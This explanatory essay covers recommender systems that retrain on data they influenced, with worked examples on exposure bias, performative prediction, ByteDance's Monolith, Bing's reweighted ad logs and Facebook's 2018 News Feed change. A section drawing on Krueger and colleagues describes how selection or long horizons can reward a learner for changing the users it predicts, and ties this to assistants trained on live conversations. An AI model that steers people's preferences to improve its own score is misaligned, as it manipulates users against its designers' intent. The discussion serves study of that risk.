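# Recommender systems that retrain on their own influence, and what they teach about assistants that learn from live use

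## How a recommender comes to train on data it caused

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each person from a stock too large for anyone to look through. Video sites, shops, music services and news feeds use them, and advertising systems do much the same when they choose which advert to show. Most recommenders learn from behaviour. The company records what people click, watch and buy, and regularly retrains the system's model on those records. But those people were choosing from what an earlier version of the model had shown them. The model therefore learns in part from its own effects, which engineers call a feedback loop. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google listed hidden feedback loops among the things that make machine learning costly to maintain in production.

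Conversational assistants, the chatbots built on large language models, enter the same cycle once a developer updates their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) using conversations with live users. Recommenders have been in this cycle for much longer, so they are the obvious precedent. The precedent can be used to argue for three claims, each stronger than the last: that a learner's outputs affect its later data, that the users themselves change, and that training rewards the learner for changing them. People often infer the strongest claim from the weakest, but the evidence for each is quite different.

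### Score, show, log, retrain

The cycle starts when the model scores each item for each user by estimating how much the user will like it or how likely they are to click on it. The simplest models represent each user and each item as a short list of numbers, one per trait. To get the score, they multiply the user's number by the item's number for each trait and add the results. If a user has 0.8 for comedy and 0.2 for news, and a clip has 0.9 and 0.1, the score is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74. Chaney et al. (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, fit several seemingly unrelated recommendation methods into this form. Large systems split the work between models. Covington et al. (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe one model that generates candidates and another that ranks them.

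The site then shows the top few items and logs what the user does. The behaviour it later uses as a training signal is called engagement, and the choice of signal affects what the model learns. YouTube's engineers labelled each clicked video with the time the user spent watching it, so the ranking model learned to predict watch time as well as the click, according to a blog summary with the same title as their paper, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016).

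Finally, the company retrains the model on the log and replaces the old version. The rule that decides what users see is called a policy, and logged data are records of what a past policy showed and how people responded. The data therefore reflect both the users and the policy. Chaney and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell which clicks express a preference and which ones a recommendation caused. It also biases the usual test of a new model, in which engineers check how well the model predicts a held-back part of the log. That part also came from the old policy, so the test favours models that resemble it.

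### Four ways the data come to depend on the model

The simplest way this happens is through the exposure effect, which means that users can respond only to what they were shown. If a video never appeared on the page, the log can't show whether anyone would have clicked on it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that lenders and employers are in the same position. A lender, for example, learns about repayment only from the applicants who received a loan. At Google, Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, list "implicit selection biases" in user feedback among the difficulties that their ranking system has to reduce.

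Clicks depend on where an item is ranked as well as whether it is shown. In their simulations, Chaney and colleagues multiply an item's appeal to a user by its rank to the power −0.8, a curve they chose to approximate observed click rates. An item in tenth place then needs about 6.3 times the appeal of the item in first place to win the click. A model trained on clicks as if they measured only liking will overrate the items it had already placed at the top.

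Preference shift is a change in what a user wants. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of false news stories. Reading a false story makes it seem more accurate later, which presumably makes similar stories more attractive. Preference shift is the effect of recommenders that worries people most, but it is also the hardest to establish from a log, because the log records what users clicked rather than what they wanted.

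User-base shift changes the data by changing who uses the system, while each person's preferences stay the same. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory pieces may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, and its click predictions may then improve because the remaining readers are easier to predict. Pagan and colleagues simulated this process with two groups of users. The first had 496 members with an average interest of 0.7 in a given item, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second had 504 members with an average of 0.3. Users left if the system did not recommend the item to them, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current share of the site. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk to 89 members. Because the researchers assumed these departures, the result doesn't estimate how large the effect is on a real platform, but it does show how much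 the composition of an audience can change while individual tastes stay fixed.

In the last channel, suppliers of content such as video makers, sellers and advertisers learn what the model ranks highly and produce more of it. Pagan and colleagues call this strategic reaction an adversarial feedback loop, and they separate reactions that change the thing being measured from those that change only its measured features. A student can try to meet a college's published admission rule by learning the subject or by drilling for the entrance test, and a video maker can likewise improve the video or only the thumbnail.

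All four can run at once, and they can have the same effect on the data. Suppose the share of clicks going to football videos rises over six months. The site may have shown more football, or users may have come to like it more. People who dislike it may have left. Football channels may have got better at making clips that the model ranks highly. We can't tell which of these happened from total clicks by topic. A loop isn't always harmful, though. In another of the simulations by Pagan and colleagues, the system at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, and the loop supplied the accurate observations that removed the error.

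### A loop in which no user changes

The exposure effect alone can trap a learner. Suppose item A has a true click rate of 10% and item B has one of 12%. Users' tastes don't change, no one leaves, and no supplier reacts. The site shows each item ten times, then becomes greedy and always shows the item with the higher observed click rate.

B is the better item, but ten showings is a small sample. The chance that all ten viewers pass B over is 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 28%. The chance that A gets at least one click in its own ten showings is about 65%. Both happen about 18% of the time, and the greedy site then never shows B again. B's observed rate is zero, while A's stays above zero however many more times A is shown, because its record already includes a click.

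After another thousand showings, the log will hold roughly a hundred clicks for A and still none for B. Retraining on it will give an accurate estimate for A, but B's estimate will still rest on ten old impressions. Every new row in the log is consistent with the model's estimates, while the site loses about 20 clicks per thousand showings that B would have brought. A single click in the first ten showings would not have guaranteed that B kept being shown. B's observed rate would be 10%, and it would be shown again once A's running average dipped below that. But the next viewer has an 88% chance of not clicking, which would lower B's rate to 1 in 11, or about 9.1%, and A's average, settling near 10%, might never fall that low. The remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing options whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them.

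### Performative prediction

The theory that covers such cases is older than machine learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that changed the outcome. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the published forecast, with no jumps, then at least one forecast will come true even after it is published.

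*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. It replaces the fixed data distribution of ordinary theory with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. In repeated retraining, developers deploy the current model, collect data from D(θ), find the model that best fits those data, then deploy that model and repeat the process. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes this process as two alternating steps: developers optimize the model, and deployment shifts the distribution.

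Suppose a site uses one number, θ, to predict how many minutes of sport each user will watch in a day, and shows more sport when θ is higher. Seeing more sport increases users' taste for it and makes their habits more alike, so the minutes watched have mean 10 + 0.5θ and variance 40 − θ, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The site measures its error by squared loss, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. For any set of data, the expected squared loss equals the variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the mean, so the best prediction for a given batch of data is always its mean.

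If the first model predicts θ = 0, the resulting data has a mean of 10, so the retrained model predicts 10. That prediction raises the mean to 15, so the next model predicts 15, which raises the mean to 17.5, and so on.

| Prediction deployed | Mean of the outcomes that follow | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 140 |
| 10 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 25 | 31.25 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 22.5 | about 24.1 |
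| 20 (where retraining settles) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 22 (the optimum) | 21 | 18 | 19 |

The process stops at 20, because a site that predicts 20 gets data with a mean of 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it best fits the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the world reacts to the model. In the example, each unit of prediction moves the mean by half a unit, so every round halves the remaining distance to 20. Had each unit moved the mean by one and a half, the predictions would have kept growing, from 10 to 25 to 47.5 and beyond. The general theorem requires a loss that curves enough to give one best model for any given data (strong convexity, measured by γ) and whose slope does not change too abruptly as the data change (smoothness, measured by β). Similar models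 must also produce similar data, with a sensitivity ε that caps how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in the parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is smaller than γ/β, which means the loss must curve strongly enough relative to the shift in the data that each new deployment causes.

Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any one of these conditions is not met. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. The continuity condition of the 1950s ruled out this kind of jump in the response.

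The theorem offers limited reassurance about real systems. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework to make the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the basic version is also stateless, meaning that deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution both times, whatever happened in between. This doesn't hold for people whose tastes still reflect last year's feed, although later extensions of the theory allow for some memory. D(θ) also doesn't specify a mechanism, since any of the four channels can produce it. My sport example counts as preference shift only because I stipulated a change in taste.

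Developers separately choose how often to deploy the model. They can release it after every update or gather more data from the current version first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that immediate release works well where the model's influence is weak, and that training converges faster with more data between releases where the influence is strong.

### Stable is not the same as optimal

Retraining stops at a prediction of 20, but the loss is lowest at 22. A learner that accounted for its own influence on the data would compare the final column of the table across every possible prediction and choose 22. The mean would then be 21, so the prediction would be off by 1, which adds 1 to the loss. But people would also be easier to predict, because the variance would drop to 18. That drop more than offsets the error and brings the total loss to 19.

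Retraining alone will not find this improvement. At the stable point, it tests candidate predictions against the existing data, which have mean 20 and variance 20. On those data, a prediction of 22 has an expected loss of 20 + 4 = 24. Deploying 22 would change the data and lower the loss by 5, to 19. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first part of such a calculation learning, which means doing well under current conditions, and the second part steering, which means moving conditions to where the loss is lower. *Performative Power* (2022) makes a corresponding distinction between ex-ante optimization, which fits a model to past data, and ex-post optimization, which accounts for the data that the model will cause.

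I assumed that the variance falls, but in the coin-flip example of Perdomo and colleagues it falls without that assumption. The model's score shifts the odds of the coin it is predicting, and a biased coin is easier to predict than a fair one, so the optimal model gives more extreme scores than the stable one. If the loss is strongly convex and not too sensitive to the data, the distance between the two models is at most proportional to ε, so steering can help only slightly when the model has little influence.

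Data collected at a stable point also cannot reveal what is wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The greedy site that shows only A is in much the same position, because it observes nothing that counts against its choice, even though B would do better. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish effects on an app's existing users from effects on everyone who might use it. In their worst case, the existing users' behaviour misleadingly fulfils the predictions while the wider population's behaviour negates them. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

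In the table, plain retraining raised average viewing from 10 minutes to 20, though no step rewarded the system for changing users. Each model was only fitted to the data that came before it. The learner that was rewarded for its influence raised viewing just one minute further. So a large change in users is weak evidence that training rewarded the change, and users can change even without such a reward.

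### When a learner has a reason to change its users

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's input data that the learner's own behaviour causes. The term is neutral, since some of these changes are desirable. For example, a collision alarm that works reduces collisions and so changes its own data. Krueger and colleagues are concerned about a learner that improves its score by changing the people it predicts, when its designers wanted better predictions of those people as they were.

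They grade the danger by whether an incentive for some behaviour is present, revealed or pursued. The incentive is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually shows the behaviour.

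In the sport example the incentive to steer is present, since steering gives a loss of 19 rather than 20. Plain retraining hides this incentive because it compares predictions only on existing data, where 22 looks worse. Suppose the company instead runs twenty versions of the model on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A version that predicts 22 now beats one that predicts 20. The loss function hasn't changed, but the selection step reveals the incentive because it compares versions on data they caused. The company might still not end up with a version that steers, perhaps because none of the twenty predicts close to 22 or because random variation outweighs a difference of 1 in loss. Krueger and colleagues tested roughly this kind of selection in simulation.

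Time horizon has a similar effect. A myopic learner optimizes only the immediate response, while a long-horizon learner optimizes the sum of responses over many future steps. If the viewers in the example take a day to react, switching from 20 to 22 raises the loss by 4, to 24, on the first day and lowers it by 1 on every day after that. A myopic learner counts only the first day's increase, so it stays at 20. A learner that adds up the losses over six days or more gets a lower total by switching, and the reduction grows with the horizon.

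Myopia therefore only removes one reason to change people. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that having no incentive to change someone's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since good arguments also change people's minds, and a system built to prevent that would also do harm.

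## Training on clicks within minutes: ByteDance's Monolith and ad click models

The theory does not specify how long one turn of the loop takes. Engineers at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, wanted it to take minutes, and *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system they built to do this. The product named in the paper is BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance service for other businesses, so the paper is not evidence of how TikTok ranks videos.

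Monolith's engineers wanted to update the model quickly because users' interests change. A person can "shift their zeal every next minute", they write, so a model trained on yesterday's log is already out of date. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, meaning that the distribution of the training data changes over time. Sculley and colleagues had listed hidden feedback loops as a maintenance problem, but Monolith's engineers set out to build a feedback loop. One of their diagrams shows it running from the user to the model, to training, and back to the user. They present online learning (repeatedly updating a deployed model on data that arrive while it serves users) as the way to close that loop sooner.

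### From a click to a changed model

Each training example combines features describing the situation in which the system made its choice, such as the user and the item, with a label recording what the user then did. Monolith puts features in one queue and user actions in another, and they can arrive in any order. A program called the joiner pairs them by a key unique to each request and passes the example to a third queue, which feeds the training machines.

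A shopper may buy a product days after seeing it, and memory is too small to hold the features of every pending recommendation that long. The joiner therefore keeps older features on disk and searches there when it finds no match for an action in memory.

This keeps the late purchase in the training data, but it doesn't determine what the model should learn before the purchase happens. Suppose 4% of viewers will buy a snack within minutes and 4% will buy a sofa after three days. A system that treats no purchase within an hour as a refusal will record 4% for the snack and 0% for the sofa. It will then favour whatever people respond to quickly, though nobody chose that objective. Waiting longer makes the labels more accurate but leaves the model more out of date.

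Liu and colleagues don't give a cutoff for Monolith. *CS3* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that holds each displayed item for a waiting period before training on it. Another approach is to change the loss function. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* compares several loss functions for late feedback with ordinary log loss. The best three raised relative cross-entropy, which measures improvement over always guessing the average rate, from 7.8 to about 13.6. A measure of how well the model ordered the ads rose only from 0.587 to 0.593. Late clicks seem to have distorted the predicted click rates much more than the ranking.

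Most recommendations get no response, so engineers discard many of the non-clicks to keep them from swamping the clicks. Suppose 1,000 showings bring 20 clicks, a rate of 2%. If the system trains on all 20 clicks but only a tenth of the 980 non-clicks, it learns from 118 examples and predicts a rate of about 17%. The odds of a click have gone from 20:980 to 20:98, which is ten times too high. Monolith corrects the log-odds (the logarithm of that ratio) when it serves predictions. Here it would subtract log 10, which brings the prediction back to 2%. Liu and colleagues call the corrected model an unbiased estimator of the original distribution, but that distribution covers only what the system showed. The correction therefore accounts for the discarded non-clicks but not for items that an earlier model never displayed.

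The training machines send their updates to training parameter servers, which store the newest version of the model. Separate serving parameter servers hold the copy that answers users' requests. ByteDance doesn't replace that copy all at once, because it takes up several terabytes and has to keep working while it changes. Most of it consists of embeddings, also called sparse parameters, which are lists of numbers that each represent one user, item or other category. Any short stretch of data changes only a small share of the embeddings, so Monolith tracks which ones have changed since the last transfer and sends only those, at intervals measured in minutes. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, Monolith sends about 400 megabytes.

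The dense parameters are the network weights that predictions share. They change slowly, so Monolith copies them only once a day, when traffic is lowest. Monolith therefore answers an evening request with embeddings that are minutes old and network weights from the night before. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss from the mismatch.

They had also expected to need frequent backups, but a daily snapshot of the training servers was enough. With 1,000 servers and a failure rate of 0.01% per server per day, one server fails about every ten days. If 15 million daily users are spread evenly across the servers, each failure loses at most a day's feedback from 15,000 users.

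To save memory, Monolith doesn't create an embedding for an ID until it has appeared a minimum number of times, and it deletes embeddings that have gone unused for a set period. Liu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that rare IDs have little effect on accuracy. But an item can be rare because earlier models seldom showed it, in which case the filter adds to the exposure effect.

### What fresher parameters are worth

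To measure the gain from frequent updates, Liu and colleagues replayed a public seven-day log of ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and split the last two into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces, equivalent to updating roughly every five hours, every hour or every half-hour. The model predicted the clicks in each piece before training on it, while a comparison model received no training after the fifth day. They scored the models by AUC, the percentage chance that a model rates a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing would score 50 and perfect ordering 100.

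| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| About 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| About 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Updating every five hours, about as often as the company Cursor has retrained its coding assistant, gave about two thirds of the largest gain. Shortening the interval from an hour to half an hour raised the score by only 0.02. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but in their replay they tested none shorter than thirty minutes, and the gains were already flattening at that point.

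They also ran a live A/B test, which compares two versions of a system on separate shares of real traffic. On one of ByteDance's ad models, online training improved AUC over batch training by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. This is hard to reconcile with the replay, where the largest gain was about half a percent of the comparison model's score. Liu and colleagues give neither the formula behind the live percentages nor the age of the batch model. The live models also chose which ads to show. If the engineers scored each model on its own traffic, the two models were tested on different sets of ads, which could explain part of the gap. I would trust the live test for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

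*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that the best handling of data freshness, learning rates and sampling improved predictions slightly, but much less than adding a high-value feature or picking the right model. The most useful features recorded the history of the user or the ad. Such features can keep predictions somewhat current without retraining, because a count of someone's recent clicks can change as soon as they click.

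Google's search advertising already learned from a stream of clicks in 2013. In *Ad Click Prediction*, McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013) describe a model with billions of coefficients that needs only one pass over its training examples. They tested it much as ByteDance later tested its replayed model, by recording the prediction for each new example before training on it. They did not measure the value of freshness, but they did encounter the feedback loop. An ad auction needs calibrated predictions, so that ads with a predicted click rate of 3% get clicks about 3% of the time. Engineers can correct a model whose predictions are too high, but the correction changes which ads win the auction and therefore which ads the next data come from. McMahan and colleagues note that this loop rules out theoretical guarantees about the effect of calibration without strong additional assumptions.

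### Update frequencies in 2025 and 2026

Recent engineering papers give intervals from seconds to about an hour, but the figures measure different things. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the shortest, from Instagram Reels, where a video's embedding now takes about 20 seconds to travel from training to serving, down from about five minutes. The system computes these embeddings from the video's features, even for videos with no user responses in the training data, so the 20 seconds isn't the time from a click to a changed recommendation.

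Kuaishou's advertising system, which serves over 400 million people a day, usually goes from showing an ad to updating its model within an hour, and often in about 30 minutes, according to Wang and colleagues. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a live experiment with a recommender that receives an update every ten minutes. Each update takes tens of minutes to complete, so the model has typically learned from events less than an hour old. *LiveForesighter* (2025) describes a trainer for Kuaishou's live-streaming services that pushes a new version of the model to users after a few training steps.

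Data transfer limits how much faster the largest systems can update. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance production system changed within ten minutes. Sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes over 26 minutes, so more parameters change before the transfer ends. In their tests on ByteDance data, accuracy fell quickly between updates and recovered sharply after each one. They propose training small corrections on the serving machines, which would avoid most of the wait.

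At Instagram the benefit was greatest for new videos. Views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled, and views of those less than an hour old rose by 6–7%. Freshness explains only part of this, because Na and colleagues also enlarged the store of embeddings by half and began scoring the roughly 4% of items that the old system had skipped. The two groups in their A/B test therefore saw videos from different pools, and this difference in exposure affected the results. New videos draw less immediate engagement than established ones, so Na and colleagues warn that a short test understates the benefit.

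### Telling outside drift from drift the system caused

When accuracy falls between updates, we know that the data have changed, but not why. Liu and colleagues attribute this to users' changing interests. In *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), who work on ads for ByteDance's Chinese video app, attribute it to new items and new user interests. When they train the part of the model that generates candidates, they also give zero weight to any ad that the system didn't show.

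The Criteo replay gives the assumption some support. The log already existed, so the replayed model can't have caused the changes it tracked, and updating still helped. But a working ad system had chosen the ads in that log and may have caused some of the drift.

A live site has no such fixed log. Suppose a user watches two cooking clips on Monday. Within minutes the model raises its estimate of her interest in cooking and shows her more of it, and by Friday half her clicks go to cooking. As with the earlier rise in football clicks, she may have developed the interest on her own, picked it up from the clips, or clicked on cooking because it filled the page. Monolith's paired features and actions could look the same in each case. Prediction accuracy wouldn't distinguish these causes either, since a model can predict her next click well whether it followed the change or caused it. Frequent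 updates make this harder because engineers can check whether behaviour jumps the morning after a nightly release, but they have no clear before and after to compare when the model changes every few minutes.

To find out whether she is just clicking on what fills the page, the system would have to log propensities, the probabilities with which the policy showed each item, and explore by making some choices at random. Suppose it fills one slot in a hundred at random. Showing more cooking clips elsewhere won't by itself raise their click rate in those slots, so a rise there means people are responding to cooking differently.

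To learn why they respond differently, the company would need to randomly assign some users to a model that it has stopped updating and keep them on it for months as a comparison group. Suppose the click rate on cooking in the random slots starts at 5% in both groups, and six months later it is 6% with the frozen model and 9% with the live one. Something common to both groups, such as a fashion for cooking, would account for one point of the live group's rise, and the continual updates would account for the other three. The log would also have to record each user's group, the model version behind each request and who stopped using the site. Otherwise the company could mistake user-base shift for preference shift, because the rate could also rise if people who dislike cooking left the live version.

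Even this comparison doesn't show how people would behave without a recommender, because the frozen model also influences its users and still responds to their latest clicks through its features. If the live model favours cooking clips and video makers respond by producing better ones, both groups will see them, and a change that the system caused will look like outside drift.

Liu and colleagues don't describe any propensity logging, random slots or long-term comparison group. They compared two versions in a live ad test for a week, but the result they reported was how well each one predicted clicks.

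## Advertisers and publishers who adapt to the ranking model

Engineers at Microsoft added random variation to the live system that places ads on the search engine Bing, and kept a record of it. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) explain how to use such a record to work out what a different policy would have done. They also take up the harder problem of advertisers who watch their results and change their bids when the system changes.

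### How a predicted click rate sets a price

An advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click from someone who searches for certain words. For each search, a model estimates how likely the person is to click each eligible ad in each position. The system multiplies that estimate by the bid to get the ad's rank-score, then picks the arrangement of ads with the highest total. An ad can take a position only if its score meets a minimum, the reserve. The reserves for the most prominent positions, the mainline, therefore determine which ads go in the sidebar.

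The winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place. Suppose a florist bids $2 with a predicted click rate of 3%, which scores 6 cents, and a supermarket bids $1 with a predicted rate of 8%, which scores 8 cents. The supermarket wins and pays 75 cents per click, because 75 cents times 8% equals the florist's 6 cents. If retraining raised the supermarket's estimate to 10%, its price would fall to 60 cents. If retraining cut the estimate to 5%, the florist would take the spot. Either change would happen without a new bid from either business, and would give both a reason to bid differently. Bottou and colleagues note that some advertisers also write deceptive ads that attract clicks and send people to spam sites.

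### Why the click log misleads

Bing's model predicted clicks on the second mainline ad without using information about the ad above it. To test whether the top ad affected those clicks, Bottou and colleagues selected two groups of 2,000 pages from three hours of logs. In one group, the model had predicted a click rate below 15% for the top ad, and in the other, 15% or more. They counted the clicks on the second ad in each group.

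| Predicted click rate of top ad | Clicks on second ad, all pages | Where the second ad's own predicted rate was low | Where it was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.1% (92 of 1,823) | 18.1% (32 of 176) |
| 15% or more | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.8% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

Over all pages, the second ad was clicked more often when the top ad was strong, but among pages with similar predictions for the second ad, it was clicked less often. This happens because a quarter of the pages with a strong top ad also had a high prediction for the second ad, against about 9% of the others, and clicks on the second ad are more common when its prediction is high.

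The searcher's intention is the likely explanation. Someone looking for car insurance is more willing to click any ad, which raises both predictions and the number of clicks. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Splitting the pages by the second ad's prediction removes some of the influence of intention, but another confounder that nobody has thought of could reverse the result again. The counts are also small enough that chance could explain any of these gaps, so the table is more useful as an example of confounding than as a measurement of the top ad's effect.

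If the split is right and strong top ads do take clicks from the ads below them, a model with this extra input would predict clicks more accurately, but Bing might still lose money by using it. The model would lower its click estimates for second ads on commercial searches, so some of those ads would miss the reserve and drop to the sidebar, where fewer people click.

### Reweighting a randomized log

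Random choices break the link with the searcher's intention. If the system picks an item by a weighted coin toss and logs the propensity, engineers can estimate how another policy would have performed on the same traffic:

estimated click rate = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × π*(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of showings, and yᵢ is 1 if showing i led to a click and 0 if it didn't. The information the system had about the user and the request is xᵢ, and the item it showed is aᵢ. The old policy chose that item with probability π, and the new policy would have chosen it with probability π*. Each click therefore counts for more if the new policy would have chosen the item more often.

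Suppose the old policy shows A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%, whoever the user is. In 1,000 showings, A appears 900 times and gets 45 clicks, and B appears 100 times and gets 8. The new policy would show A 10% of the time and B 90%. Each click on A therefore has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and each click on B has a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The new policy's estimated click rate is (45/9 + 8 × 9)/1,000 = 77/1,000, or 7.7%, compared with the 5.3% that the old policy got.

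That estimate depends heavily on eight clicks. If B had drawn six or ten, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been 5.9% or 9.5%. The weights become even more extreme when they multiply over many small choices, as in a long generated text.

If the old policy had never shown B, we could not estimate the new policy's click rate, because the weight for B would be 0.9 divided by zero and the log would contain no clicks on B. Suppose the log held 1,000 showings of A with 50 clicks. The new policy shows A 10% of the time, so A would contribute half a percentage point to its click rate. B, shown the other 90% of the time, might get no clicks or a click every time, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%. Another million showings of A would not narrow that range. Bottou and colleagues report this uncertainty separately from the uncertainty due to a small sample, since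 only the second shrinks when engineers collect more of the same data.

In the Bing experiment, the system multiplied the mainline reserves by a random number drawn for each page. The numbers averaged 1, and 95% lay between 0.52 and 1.74. After five weeks the engineers had records of 22 million pages, which they reweighted to estimate ads shown, clicks and revenue at other reserve levels. They also ran a separate share of traffic with the reserves about 18% lower, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly raised the number of mainline ads but did not significantly change clicks or revenue.

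Searchers see the ads but not the reserves, and many different multipliers would have produced the same set of ads. The engineers therefore weighted each page by the probability of its set of ads instead of the probability of the exact multiplier, which gave usable click estimates over a wider range of reserves from the same data.

### When advertisers answer with new bids

All of these estimates describe what would have happened if nobody had reacted. Bottou and colleagues call this the isolation assumption, and they designed the experiment to fit it by assigning page views at random without regard to who was searching, so no user got a consistently different Bing. But each page adds a little to the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers, and they estimate that these contributions take a few weeks to build up into measurable effects.

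An ordinary A/B test can measure the users' reaction if it runs long enough. It works poorly for advertisers, because several compete in every auction, so those in the treatment group would bid against those in the control group. Bottou and colleagues write that controlling for users and advertisers at once is "probably impossible".

They propose calculating the advertisers' response instead, assuming that advertisers are rational. An advertiser that has settled on a bid has presumably found that a slightly higher one wouldn't be worth the extra cost. If bidding ten cents more would bring it 20 more clicks and add $30 to its bill, a click must be worth about $1.50 to it. Microsoft can't measure the effect of a higher bid by randomizing bids, because advertisers expect prices based on the bids they entered. But the rank-score is the bid times the predicted click rate, so multiplying the prediction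 by a random number has the same effect on which ads appear.

With these values, the engineers can work out how far each bid would move after a small change to the scoring model. They then add the effect of the new bids to the direct effect of the change. Suppose a slightly higher reserve price would raise revenue by 0.5% if bids stayed the same, but advertisers would then lower their bids, reducing revenue by 0.7%. A test that ended before the bids fell would show a gain, even though the change would reduce revenue by 0.2% in the long run.

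The calculation holds only for small changes. It omits advertisers whose ads appear too rarely to show what a click is worth to them, and advertisers who might enter the auction after the change. Bottou and colleagues checked their reserve estimates against live traffic, but they say the wider programme of modelling everyone's reactions is not yet fully realized.

### What Facebook reweighted in 2018

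A publisher's response to a ranking model is much harder to calculate than an advertiser's bid, because a bid is a single number with a clear purpose, while a publisher can change anything about what it writes.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced a new goal for Facebook's News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that each user sees. He said the company's product teams would stop focusing on relevant content and try to bring about "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Users would see more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands. Another motive for the change was that users had been commenting, liking and resharing less, according to internal documents described by Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

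*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on leaked documents, gives the point values Facebook used to rank posts. A like earned one point, a reaction such as the angry emoji or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned thirty. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how closely the people were connected. Before those multipliers, a post with 200 likes scored 200, while one with 20 likes and ten significant comments scored 320. Facebook also boosted posts that its model predicted would draw comments or shares further down a chain of reshares.

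In Facebook's tests that August, people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list about things white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti could see his own company's figures, but he also had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

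Political parties made similar complaints. Two Facebook researchers wrote in an internal report in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that 80% of its posts were negative, up from half, and blamed the new algorithm for the change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

An outside check supports only part of the Polish account. In a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted, Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski's analysis doesn't refute Facebook's report, because the report did not name the party behind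 the 80% figure and he looked only at official pages. It suggests a clearer effect of the ranking on which posts spread than on what the two main parties posted.

Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages during the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The clashes could account for much of that rise, and the period began before Facebook changed its ranking.

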